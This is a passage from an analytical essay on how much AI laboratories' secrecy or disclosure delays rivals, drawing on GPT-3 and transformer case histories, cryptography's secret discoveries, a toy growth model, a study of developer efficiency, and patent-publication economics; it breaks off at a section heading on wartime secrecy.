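Cottier used the same six months, with the same interval, for how long any other developer would have taken to produce a model like GPT-3 if OpenAI had published neither the model nor the scaling laws behind it. These laws, in a paper from January 2020, predicted how much a language model improves with more compute, data and parameters. It is hard to see how both figures can be six months. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper, with the benefit of the push. If the push saved six months, DeepMind would have needed about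 13 months without it:

time saved = 13 − 7 = 6 months

No other developer is known to have had a comparable model before Gopher. The South Korean company Naver was the first other developer to announce one, HyperClova, a year after GPT-3. About a year therefore seems a better central estimate of the time to rediscovery than six months, though both are well inside Cottier's interval.

A rediscovery might also have gone unreported because a team about to announce a model similar to GPT-3 held back to avoid looking second. Cottier thought this less than 50% likely, because such a team would probably have extended its work and published within six months, and nobody did.

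Cottier couldn't tell which kind of disclosure produced the speed-up. DeepMind's staff might have heard about GPT-3 before the paper came out, read the paper, or noticed the public excitement that began some weeks later, and Irving didn't say which he meant. The scaling laws paper could also have produced it, since Cottier thought a well-prepared team could plausibly have gone from that paper to a model of GPT-3's size in about four months.

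A laboratory deciding what to withhold would need to know what prompted DeepMind to act. If DeepMind acted on what it had heard privately, holding back the paper would have changed little. If it acted on the public excitement, OpenAI could have published the paper and delayed access to the model instead. The six months covers every way rivals learned of GPT-3, and the paper's share could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly all of it.

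### Techniques that several groups found

Multiple discovery, in which separate groups find the same thing independently, is the most direct evidence that a technique would have appeared anyway. Chain-of-thought prompting is a recent example. The user has a language model write out intermediate steps before it answers, which helps with problems that take several steps of reasoning. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when it developed GPT-3, claims in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that the technique appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release. He adds that people inside OpenAI had discussed it before training the model.

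Christiano was in a position to know about the internal discussions, but he doesn't list the independent cases, and he makes the claim while arguing that sharing information about what models can do speeds up progress less than people fear. The claim is still plausible, because anyone could try the technique by typing a different prompt. It only became worth trying once a model was good enough, and everyone with access to GPT-3 got such a model at the same moment. Rediscovery should be fast whenever many people get the last thing they need for a technique at once.

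The early discoveries didn't spread far, which Christiano attributes to limited access to GPT-3 and the fact that the technique didn't work very well yet. The technique became widely known only after Google researchers published systematic results in January 2022, about a year and a half later. Their paper's main contribution was evidence that the technique worked on very large models, so the date to estimate is when somebody else would have produced similar evidence. That could have been much later than the first rediscovery of the idea.

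AI companies rarely reveal when they first had a technique. Cryptography has better records because some people who kept its secrets later published dated accounts.

| Technique | Private discovery | Independent public discovery | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption, shown to be possible | January 1970, GCHQ | 1976 | 6 years |
| The practical method now called RSA | November 1973, GCHQ | 1977 | 3½ years |
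| A close relative of Diffie–Hellman key exchange | 1974, GCHQ | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974, IBM | 1988 to 1990 | 14 to 16 years |

Before public-key cryptography, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. With a public key, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a separate private key can read it. James Ellis, a mathematician at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in a classified report that this was possible, but he had no practical way to do it. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found workable methods nearly four years later.

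Secondary accounts disagree about the dates. Cryptographer Bruce Schneier's 1998 article *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* puts Ellis's paper in 1960, and the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* gives 1973 for all three men's work. Ellis's report is dated January 1970, and Cocks's is dated 20 November 1973. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis dates the first public suggestion of the idea to a paper that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman wrote in April 1976.

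The American researchers did not know of the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in December 1997. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. The estimate of GCHQ's lead depends heavily on the starting point. Ellis had the idea about six years before the public did, but GCHQ was only two to four years ahead with anything usable. The academics went from the idea to RSA in about a year, while GCHQ had taken nearly four. More people can work on a problem when it is public, so the time a secret group needed for a step may overstate how long an open field would need.

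Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret much longer. An attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes through the cipher. The unknown key cancels out of part of the calculation, so patterns in the differences can reveal the key. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* presented the method as a new type of attack on ciphers like DES, which became the American encryption standard in 1977. But Coppersmith (1994) wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the IBM team designing DES had known the method by 1974 and had strengthened the cipher against it.

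IBM published the whole cipher but withheld the reasons for its design. IBM and the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, had agreed that publishing the reasons would reveal a powerful attack and that the United States would lose an advantage. Coppersmith was on the design team and says he has strong opinions about its history. However, readers can check the design criteria he lists against the published cipher, and outsiders had already worked out several of them.

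After 14 years in which nobody outside had found the method, at least three groups were working with it or something close to it within about two years. Bert den Boer used some of its ideas in 1988 to attack the four-round version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began studying the method the same year, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on a newer version of FEAL, and several papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed.

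The secret itself may partly explain the delay. DES, the most prominent public cipher, resisted the attack, so researchers who tried variations of it on the full cipher would have seen little reason to continue. The early public successes were against a weaker cipher and a shortened version of DES. AI usually has no such obstacle, because a better training method lowers the cost of almost any model.

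These gaps probably overstate how long an AI technique would stay undiscovered. Far more people now work on AI than worked on cryptography outside governments in the 1970s, and they change employers more freely. On the other hand, historians can only study secrets that their keepers eventually disclosed, so the record omits any method that nobody has rediscovered and no agency has released.

### Had Google kept the transformer

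The transformer is the hardest important case to judge. Google researchers published it in June 2017, and nearly all large language models have used it since. Earlier language systems were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and so left chips that can do thousands of calculations at once idle much of the time. The transformer uses attention to relate all the words of a text to each other in parallel.

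Most of the transformer's parts were already public. In 2014, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had added attention to a recurrent translation system, which let it give more weight to the most relevant words of the original sentence. By early 2017, several groups had used attention to relate words within a single text. In May 2017, about five weeks before Google's paper, Facebook researchers published a translation system that replaced recurrence with convolutions, which process neighbouring words together, and combined them with attention. Everyone who trained large models had reason to want something faster than recurrence, so a replacement would probably have appeared within a year or so without Google's paper.

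It is less clear that the replacement would have been as good. Google's design also needed several attention operations running in parallel, a signal for each word's position, and techniques that keep deep networks trainable. Researchers already knew most of these separately, but no other group is known to have been close to the same combination. Facebook's system shows that a strong team could remove recurrence and still choose something other than a transformer. Researchers satisfied with convolutions might have spent years improving them.

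OpenAI's first GPT model, from June 2018, gives some idea of what OpenAI would have lost at first without Google's transformer paper. OpenAI compared its transformer with a recurrent network trained in the same way, and the recurrent network scored 5.6 points lower on average across its language tests. OpenAI had already trained a large recurrent language model on product reviews in 2017, so it could have begun its GPT work without Google's paper, with worse results. The loss would probably have grown as models grew, if the transformer's advantage increases with scale as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests.

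Since 2023, researchers have built new kinds of recurrent network that compete with transformers, at least at moderate sizes. These networks are weak evidence about 2018, because their designers had years of experience with transformers to draw on and much better hardware.

If Google had kept the transformer secret, it might also have slowed the frontier itself, even though secrecy normally holds back only outsiders. Google and DeepMind had the transformer and plenty of computing power, but OpenAI was the first to train one at the scale of GPT-3. A former DeepMind employee writes in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* that DeepMind clearly had the technical ability and resources for large language models. Without a published design, OpenAI, the company most willing to bet on it, would have had to wait for a leak or a substitute.

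Others might have taken six months to two years to find something about as good. This range is a judgement, not a published estimate. Facebook had come close and demand for faster training was strong, which suggests a shorter wait, but no known rival had the same design, which suggests a longer one. Google could hardly have kept the secret much longer, since it would have wanted to use the design in products, and all eight researchers who wrote the paper had left the company by 2023.

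### What a demonstration gives away

Knowing that something is possible can shorten the search for it even when the method stays secret. The largest time saving may come from deciding to start sooner. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it worked. A manager who gives it a 10% chance should reject it, because the expected return is only $5 million. If a rival's demonstration raises the chance to 60%, the expected return is $30 million and the manager should approve it. The same reasoning applies to any laboratory with more ideas than computing power.

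A demonstration also helps once a team has started work. If there are ten equally plausible approaches and each takes two months to test, a team that tries them one at a time will need 5.5 attempts on average, or 11 months, to find the right one. If the demonstration and the hints that come with it rule out all but two, the average is 1.5 attempts, or three months. The team also has less reason to give up after a failure, because it knows its own attempt was at fault.

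A demonstration can supply the kind of insight that Rethink Priorities found missing at Google and DeepMind before GPT-3. OpenAI withheld the method behind o1, but rivals followed within months. Shamir's 1989 presentation resembles a pure demonstration, and Murphy's paper followed a year later, but Coppersmith does not say that the presentation prompted the paper. Den Boer's published work could have led Murphy to the method without Shamir's presentation.

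When a laboratory is going to release a product anyway, the baseline for estimating a paper's effect is how long rivals would take to rediscover the method after seeing the product. Suppose rivals would need 18 months if they heard nothing, six months after seeing the product, and two months with a full paper as well. The product and the paper together save them 16 months, but adding the paper to the product saves only four. Crediting the paper with all 16 months overstates its effect by a factor of four. If the laboratory could also have delayed the product, however, counting only four months understates the effect of disclosure.

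### Hindsight and the lone inventor

Most techniques look obvious once they work. The parts of the transformer seem to lead straight to it when listed in order, but a list made in early 2017 would also have included many parts that led nowhere. Turc's view that GPT-3 wasn't surprising has this hindsight problem, since Cottier interviewed her two years after the event, and so does the researcher's view that other laboratories were a year behind. Evidence from before the disclosure is better, such as a rival's project that was already under way, a published near miss, or a written forecast. DeepMind's scale-up in late 2019 and Facebook's system of May 2017 are useful for this reason.

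Inventors of a technique often make the opposite mistake. They know how many attempts they made but can't see anyone else's, so they tend to assume that others would have needed just as long. Diffie and Hellman couldn't have known about Ellis's work, and Ellis had no way to tell how soon outsiders would catch up. Labs today can't see the work of rivals that don't publish, either. Hearing nothing about a competing version is still some evidence that none exists, but it is weaker evidence than when most companies published.

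Christiano offers a check on claims that a technique was unique. He says that when people list what sped AI up, the effects they claim often add up to far more than the total variation in the pace of progress. If ten discoveries came within three years and someone believes each brought the field forward by a year, they should probably lower most of those estimates.

The check doesn't apply when a result needs two techniques together. Losing either one delays the result by the full amount, so the separate effects can correctly add up to more than the total. A language model like GPT-3 needed both a design that scaled well and a developer willing to pay for the scale. Losing either the transformer or OpenAI's willingness to spend might have delayed it by a year. If both had been missing, the delay might have been only a little more than a year, because others could have solved the two problems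 at the same time.

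## Turning a lag into a change in the rate of progress

If a rival learns a technique nine months later than it otherwise would, the delay to transformative AI may be shorter than that, because the rival has ideas of its own in the meantime and its computing power keeps growing. The small model below illustrates how much of a lag turns into delay. Its numbers are invented, though some are close to published growth rates, and nobody has fitted the model to data.

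It measures effective compute in natural-log units, so gains from different sources can be added together. A gain of one unit multiplies effective compute by about 2.7, and a gain of 10 units multiplies it by about 22,000.

### If ideas only add up

Suppose four equal laboratories each find techniques worth 0.3 units a year. Each laboratory uses its own techniques immediately and learns those of the other three after a lag of L years. Raw compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, which adds 1.5 units. Without a lag, every laboratory gains 0.3 + 0.9 + 1.5 = 2.7 units a year. With a lag, it is always missing whatever the others found in the last L years, so after t years it has gained

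2.7t − 0.9L

A goal 10 units away takes 3.79 years to reach with a three-month lag and 4.04 years with a one-year lag. The nine extra months of lag delay the goal by three months, because other laboratories' techniques supply a third of the growth (0.9 of 2.7 units a year). The delay would still be three months if the goal were 20 units away, because a longer lag makes each technique arrive later but doesn't change how many arrive each year.

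### If ideas build on ideas

Techniques also make other techniques easier to find. The researchers behind Chinchilla needed transformers to study, and OpenAI needed a good language model before it could train one to reason. A laboratory's progress then depends on everything it knows. If A is its efficiency,

dA/dt = a·A(t) + b·A(t − L)

where a stands for the laboratory's own work and b for what it gets from others. If efficiency grows steadily at a rate g, the others' knowledge of L years ago is smaller than their present knowledge by a factor of exp(−gL). Dividing by A gives

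g = a + b·exp(−gL)

Since g is on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial. With a = 0.3, b = 0.9 and a lag of a quarter of a year, a guess of g = 1 gives exp(−0.25) = 0.78, and 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1.00, which matches the guess.

| Lag | Efficiency growth (units a year) | Growth including compute | Years to gain 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 2.70 | 3.7 |
| 3 months | 1.00 | 2.50 | 4.0 |
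| 6 months | 0.88 | 2.38 | 4.2 |
| 1 year | 0.73 | 2.23 | 4.5 |
| 2 years | 0.58 | 2.08 | 4.8 |
| Others' ideas never arrive | 0.30 | 1.80 | 5.6 |

A longer lag now lowers the growth rate itself. Lengthening the lag from three months to one year delays reaching a goal 10 units away by just under six months, and a goal 20 units away by nearly a year. The first three months of lag add almost as much delay as the whole second year, because laboratories that already hear late from others rely mostly on their own work.

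If the lag changed today, growth would take time to settle at its new rate. Accounting for this adjustment shortens the delay by only about a week.

### Assumptions behind the delay

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each row compares a three-month lag with a one-year lag for a goal 10 units away.

| Version of the model | 3-month lag | 1-year lag | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas build on ideas, numbers as above | 4.0 years | 4.5 years | 5.8 months |
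| Ideas only add up | 3.8 years | 4.0 years | 3.0 months |
| A laboratory's own work supplies three quarters of the techniques (a = 0.9, b = 0.3) | 3.8 years | 4.0 years | 2.1 months |
| Efficiency doubles every year at the 3-month lag | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 4.1 months |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year at the 3-month lag | 2.6 years | 3.4 years | 9.0 months |
| Compute stops growing | 10.0 years | 13.7 years | 44 months |

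The estimated delay depends most on growth in compute, which brings every laboratory closer to transformative AI whatever the others disclose, and so offsets most of the delay that secrecy would otherwise cause. If power or money ran short and compute stopped growing, the same lag would delay transformative AI by almost four years.

How much the leading laboratory relies on others' work matters nearly as much. Epoch AI points out that many of the most notable innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from the companies with the most compute. If the leading laboratory makes most of its own progress, the row with a two-month delay fits it better than the row with a six-month delay.

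The permanent slowdown depends on a stronger assumption, that doubling a laboratory's stock of techniques doubles the pace at which it adds new ones. In economists' terms, it assumes that the elasticity of new ideas with respect to existing ones is exactly one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and report that this elasticity is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI also find that ideas alone don't raise it above one.

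If the elasticity is below one, steady growth in efficiency requires research effort to keep growing too. In the long run efficiency then grows in proportion to research effort, and the lag has no influence on the rate. A longer lag again costs a one-off delay. To put a number on it, take an elasticity of 0.5 and let research effort grow fast enough to keep efficiency growing at 1.2 units a year. Research is then as productive as it would be without a lag, times

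0.25 + 0.75·exp(−0.5 × 1.2 × L)

which is 0.896 at three months and 0.662 at one year. The longer lag eventually lowers efficiency by ln(0.896 ÷ 0.662) ÷ (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.6 units. At 2.7 units a year, a laboratory needs about 2.7 months to make that up.

AI systems that help with AI research increase the delay a lag causes, because a laboratory that is missing techniques also has weaker AI assistants. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would accelerate without any growth in people or compute if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the increase per point at roughly 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of their own speed. Because 9% is three fifths of the threshold, in their framework it would raise an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. The one-off delay would then grow from 2.7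 months to nearly seven, though it would take years to build up in full. They also think the 9% has been rising.

Secrecy also causes laboratories to repeat each other's research, which is not yet in the model. The longer the lag, the more likely a laboratory is to spend months on something a rival has already finished. Suppose that with a one-year lag, a fifth of all research is repeated work. Then a falls to 0.24 and b to 0.72, efficiency grows by about 0.63 units a year, and the goal is 4.7 years away instead of 4.5. That is 8.5 months later than with a three-month lag and no repetition, up from 5.8 months.

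The fifth is a guess, and it could be too high or too low. Repeating research takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and other runs that never became part of a released product. But laboratories pursue the same obvious ideas even when everyone publishes, and an independent attempt sometimes produces a better version. Pooling research also doesn't increase progress in proportion to the amount pooled. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 report by the economist Phil Trammell, who argues that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining their work.

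### Estimates of efficiency growth

Published estimates of how fast efficiency grows differ widely, partly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes the later stages and tracks the least training compute yet used to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives its author's best guess for all stages together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay by a self-described non-expert, separates changes to the core learning algorithm from everything else.

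| Source | What it measures | Growth a year | Log units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core algorithm since 2018, without the transformer | at most about 1.3× | 0.3 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pre-training on the compute trend, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 0.7 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.0 |
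| Epoch AI | All training | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) | 2.3 (0.7–3.9) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at a given level, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2.8–4.1 |

The delay in the illustration depends on the assumed growth rate, rising from about four months at 2× a year to nine months at 10×.

The highest estimates are probably the least relevant to the arrival date, because they measure the access effect, which is how much it costs to reach a level that others have already reached. Distillation lowers that cost a lot. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its larger teacher's abilities using only 3% of the teacher's training compute.

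Another part of the growth comes from better data, which spreads differently from an idea. Epoch AI thinks data may account for most of the measured progress. In the sceptical essay's example, Nanochat, a small open project, costs $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier. The essay suggests that this 600-fold saving might come from cheaper hardware (6×), the learning algorithm (5×), fitting the software to the chips (2.5×) and better training text (8×). Only the factor of 5 is the kind of saving that a paper on a new method usually describes. If a laboratory announces that it paid experts to write training examples, its rivals still have to pay for their own.

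Many estimates also assume that all laboratories have equally good techniques at any given time, which can't be true if techniques spread slowly. Parker Whitfill, an economist and one of Cunningham's co-authors, has argued that this assumption biases the results. According to Epoch AI, true growth could be up to nine times slower than one of its own estimates.

### The "secret sauce" study

None of these estimates separates what a laboratory finds itself from what it learns from others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, come closest. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They then fitted the equation

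log-odds of score = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect captures what one company does better than others in all periods, and the remainder captures what is special about a single model. There are three periods, separate effects for ten major developers, and three groups for the remaining developers.

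The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times more compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. Mertens and colleagues use this to convert the other effects into compute. An effect of size δ is worth as much as multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). For the last period compared with the first, δ is 0.692, which gives

10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789) ≈ 7.5

A developer in early 2023 therefore needed about 7.5 times as much compute as a developer in late 2024 to get the same score. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year, or 1.2 log units. However, the whole gain came between the first period and the second, after which shared progress seems to stop. Laboratories might have begun to share less, or the apparent stop might be noise, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

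At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. Compute's share rises from 77% to 88% between the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between these two models, far more than the 7.5-fold shared gain. In natural log units, the shared gain is 2.0 and the compute increase is 8.5, so the shared gain is about a fifth of the total.

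The estimated growth in compute is very large and may be overstated. The comparison starts below the frontier, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, before Llama 2. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate from a website, and Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that such figures are very uncertain. When they leave these estimates out, the best late model is DeepSeek-V3, with about 80 times Llama 2's compute, and shared progress accounts for nearly a third of the combined gain. In the illustration, with a three-month lag, techniques account for 40%. Compute is the larger factor in all of these versions, but the effect of a lag depends a good deal on which version is right.

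The shared gain also varies with the sample. The study reports separate regressions for smaller groups of models. Applying the same conversion to these gives about 2.2× for the major developers alone, where the period effect is not statistically significant, and about 51× for the larger half of their models. Those larger models are the most relevant to the frontier, but there are only 61 of them, and their estimated return to compute is much lower, which inflates any effect converted into compute.

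The study estimates that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. But we can learn almost nothing from it about the companies whose secrets matter most, because its estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show a significant difference from small developers. The estimate for OpenAI is about 10 times, with a rough 95% range from 0.2 to 550 times.

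We can use the illustration to check whether these effects reflect private techniques. If everyone's efficiency grows by 1.2 units a year and a company stays a fixed time ahead, its advantage should be exp(1.2 × years ahead). A six-month lead would give a 1.8× advantage. Microsoft's 60× advantage would require a lead of more than three years, which is hard to reconcile with rivals copying o1 within months. Better data and training on the outputs of stronger models seem more likely explanations. Mertens and colleagues count both as part of a developer's technology, and Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of savings from synthetic training text.

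A fixed developer effect cannot show how long an advantage lasts. One company might keep a single secret for two years while another loses a secret every six months and finds a new one, and the regression could give both the same effect. Measuring diffusion would require estimating how a company's advantage shrinks as others catch up, and Mertens and colleagues say they have too few models per company for that. Such changes are therefore left in the variation that the regression doesn't explain, which is large. Within the major developers, after allowing for the developer and the period, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

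The result also depends on one exam. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the shared gain is 11× and the gap between efficient and inefficient models is 186×. Compute still explains about three quarters of frontier performance there, but company advantages matter somewhat more than on the main exam. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models because it lacks data on the compute they use while answering. It therefore excludes o1 and the technique behind it, which was the most important technique to spread during the period. When Mertens and colleagues include those models, frontier progress depends less on compute, though compute remains the largest factor.

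Efficiency matters more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of about 15% (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold, and company advantages and shared progress contributed about equally. This reduction is mainly the access effect, so it has little bearing on when transformative AI arrives.

### Two published advances

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured how much compute various improvements saved by training small language models with and without them. Most of the changes made to transformers after 2017 each reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate savings, including the one from the switch from recurrent networks, predicted a total of 21.7×, but together they saved only 7.9×. Withholding one of several overlapping techniques should therefore increase the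 compute others need by less than its separately measured saving suggests.

The switch to transformers was different, because its value grew with scale. The saving was 7.9× at an easy performance target and 29× at a harder one. Extrapolating the trend for early transformers gives a saving of 77× at 2017 levels of compute and 352× at 2023 levels. The Chinchilla correction multiplies the 2023 figure by 3.7, and the remaining changes multiply it by about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360×. On a log scale, the transformer, published by Google, and the Chinchilla correction, published by DeepMind, account for 88% of that total.

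These figures depend heavily on extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the researchers extend their trend by about five orders of magnitude of compute. An earlier version of the study estimated a total above 20,000× at a somewhat larger scale. The experiments also don't test better data or the later stages of training.

The study is mostly compatible with the work of Mertens and colleagues, although one emphasises published techniques and the other compute. The period Mertens and colleagues cover begins in October 2022, when nearly every language model was a transformer and Chinchilla was already public. Their period effect therefore can't include the invention of the transformer, and it may include only the later adoption of Chinchilla. They also measure exam scores, which better data and fine-tuning can raise a lot, while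 the experiments measure how well a model predicts text, so company advantages of 60× can coexist with small gains from changes to the architecture.

They do divide the credit differently. If transformers get more out of each increase in compute than recurrent networks did, then some of the progress that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute was possible only because Google had published a better architecture. Their figure of 80% to 90% describes the effect of adding compute when 2022's techniques are already available, so it doesn't mean that publishing techniques contributed only 10% to 20% of the progress. Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the return to compute rose during the period they studied. The estimates were positive but not statistically significant, so a moderate increase remains possible.

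The experiments also cast doubt on assuming a steady growth rate, as the illustration does. If a few rare advances supply most of the gain, an average lag is of little use. Keeping one advance as important as the transformer private for a year could matter far more than doing the same with dozens of small improvements. Techniques that help only at scale are also hard to recognise in small experiments, where some might even reduce performance. Other developers may have tried such a technique on a small model and dropped it, so evidence from a large laboratory that it works could help them more than the idea itself.

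Measured growth may also fail to predict the value of future disclosures. The study considers a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each word. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to old recurrent networks but stays at 2× relative to ordinary transformers. Nobody in that example discovers anything new, and a longer lag would set no one back, yet the usual method would show rapid algorithmic progress.

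### What each released item saves a follower

Cottier estimated how much each released item saves someone trying to build a similar model. His estimates for models like GPT-3 are judgements informed by project records and interviews, with 90% intervals.

| Item | Who benefits | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters (settings such as batch size and learning rate) | Anyone replicating the model | 8% of the compute cost (1–20%) |
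| GPT-3's training code | EleutherAI, for its model GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months (1–6) |
| GPT-3's training code | Meta, for OPT-175B | 2 weeks (1–6) |
| A large dataset and the code to process it | EleutherAI | 4 weeks (1–10) |
| Weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM | Everyone working on applications | half a month (0–2) |

OpenAI published GPT-3's hyperparameters. EleutherAI couldn't afford to search for its own settings and based them on GPT-3's, which Cottier thinks saved it about two weeks. An 8% saving in compute equals 0.08 log units, or about 12 days of progress at the 2.5 units a year used in the illustration.

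OpenAI did not release the training code, so those savings are hypothetical. EleutherAI would have gained four times as much as Meta because it had fewer and less experienced engineers. Most of EleutherAI's contributors also worked part-time, which lengthens any estimate in calendar months. Meta's whole project took about 11 weeks according to its logbook, so saving two weeks would still have been a noticeable share of the total.

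The savings are even smaller for leading developers, because they have their own code. Cottier was 90% confident that code released after a long delay speeds up their next models by no more than a month. He made an exception for code with a major efficiency improvement that they didn't already know about, but found no strong evidence of such a case. He also thought the released weights would help people find better prompts and fine-tuning methods, without noticeably speeding up work on larger models.

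To convert savings of this size into a date, suppose in the illustration that every laboratory released its code with every technique, and each rival had the technique working two weeks sooner as a result. Shortening a three-month lag by two weeks raises efficiency growth from 1.00 to about 1.02 units a year. The goal 10 units away then arrives about two weeks earlier, or about five days earlier if ideas only add up.

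## Checking the estimate against patent and wartime secrecy studies

There is no controlled test of disclosure in AI, because laboratories choose what to publish and nobody can observe what rivals would have done if a laboratory had chosen differently. In some other fields, laws or accidents of timing determined when inventions became public, so economists could compare similar inventions disclosed at different times. Their results help check the assumptions in the model above that learning of an idea sooner moves others' work forward and that a longer lag does lasting damage.

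Most of these studies count the work that builds on a particular invention. That count can fall without slowing the whole field much, because researchers who can't build on one invention usually work on another. For example, if researchers switch to a different gene because of restrictions on the first, follow-on work on the first gene falls, but medicine may lose very little.

### How soon rivals learn

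In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly rivals learned about their technology. Rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process, and within about a year how a new one worked in detail. The second figure is at the upper end of the range of a few months to a year suggested earlier for large AI advances. It covers only the time information takes to spread, and a firm that knows how a process works may still need years to use it.

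*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure a later stage. The most common delay before one firm cited another's work was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These delays include the time the second firm took to do new research and write it up, so they overstate how long it went without the information. Neither source shows what would have happened if the first firm had disclosed more.

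### Earlier publication of patent applications

Before 2000, the US patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. A law passed in 1999 required it to publish most new applications 18 months after filing. In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) estimated that the law brought disclosure forward by about two years. They lowered the estimate to about 1.5 years in the published version (2023).

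The study compared how citations to 316,563 American patents and to the European applications for the same inventions changed after the law. The European office had always published applications after 18 months, so the American law changed nothing there. Because each pair describes the same invention, differences in invention quality cancel out.

Relative to their European twins, American patents received 14.7% more citations over ten years and collected their first few citations in 25% to 29% less time. Follow-on invention therefore seems to have come sooner. Some of the speed-up may be an artefact, because before publication there was no American document to cite. But anyone could already read the European twin, so the study measures only the effect of publishing a second time. When Hegde and colleagues instead used Japanese twins, which few foreigners could read, the time to the first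 citation fell by 37%, compared with 20% for European twins.

Hegde and colleagues also looked for duplicated research by measuring how much a patent's technology codes overlapped with those of later patents. Among the most similar patents, overlap fell by 2.1%, which suggests that inventors avoided repeating what they could now see. Among moderately similar patents, it rose by 12%, as inventors drew on each other's ideas. The fall is small, and it doesn't appear when the comparison uses the patents' text. Overlap measures wasted effort only indirectly, but these results don't support the previous section's guess that a one-year lag could make a fifth of all research repetitive.

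Commercial use also came sooner after the law took effect. In *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, Hegde and Luo found that biomedical companies licensed inventions about 10 months earlier.

Two results come closer to measuring the speed of the whole field. The number of American patent applications grew by about 12% relative to European ones, although patent counts can rise without faster progress. Listed firms whose patents had previously taken longest to be published also raised their research spending more than other firms, by 4% for each additional 16 months or so by which publication moved forward. This result compares firms with each other, so total spending may have risen by less if the firms with the larger increases hired researchers away from the others. It is still evidence against the theory that disclosure discourages investment, at least where patents protect the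 discoverer.

The average effect may also understate the effect on major inventions. *Forced Out of the Closet*, which used patents from 1976 to 1996, found that the rule would affect major inventions most, because they spend the longest in examination.

### Patent libraries

Before the Internet, published patents could be hard to access. Outside the patent office's headquarters, only designated libraries held complete collections and the tools to search them. There were 20 such libraries in 1975, and by 1997 every state had at least one. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compares the areas around new patent libraries with areas around other libraries in the same state that held government documents. Most patent libraries had started out as libraries of that kind.

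After a patent library opened, inventors within 15 miles produced 8% to 20% more patents. The preferred estimate is 18%, or about 3.2 extra patents a year per 100,000 people. The effect was much weaker beyond 50 miles. It was strongest in chemistry, where patents give the most specific information. Furman and colleagues found no sign that the libraries had merely drawn inventors from nearby areas. They reported in their 2018 working paper that the boost disappeared once the Internet arrived.

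Most of the additional patents used words that were new to the region but not to American patenting, so local inventors were catching up with ideas others already had. Each patent still had to contain something new, so national output probably rose, but the study can't show that the most advanced work came sooner. It mainly shows that published ideas don't fully diffuse when people can't easily find them.

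### Inventions ordered secret in the Second World War

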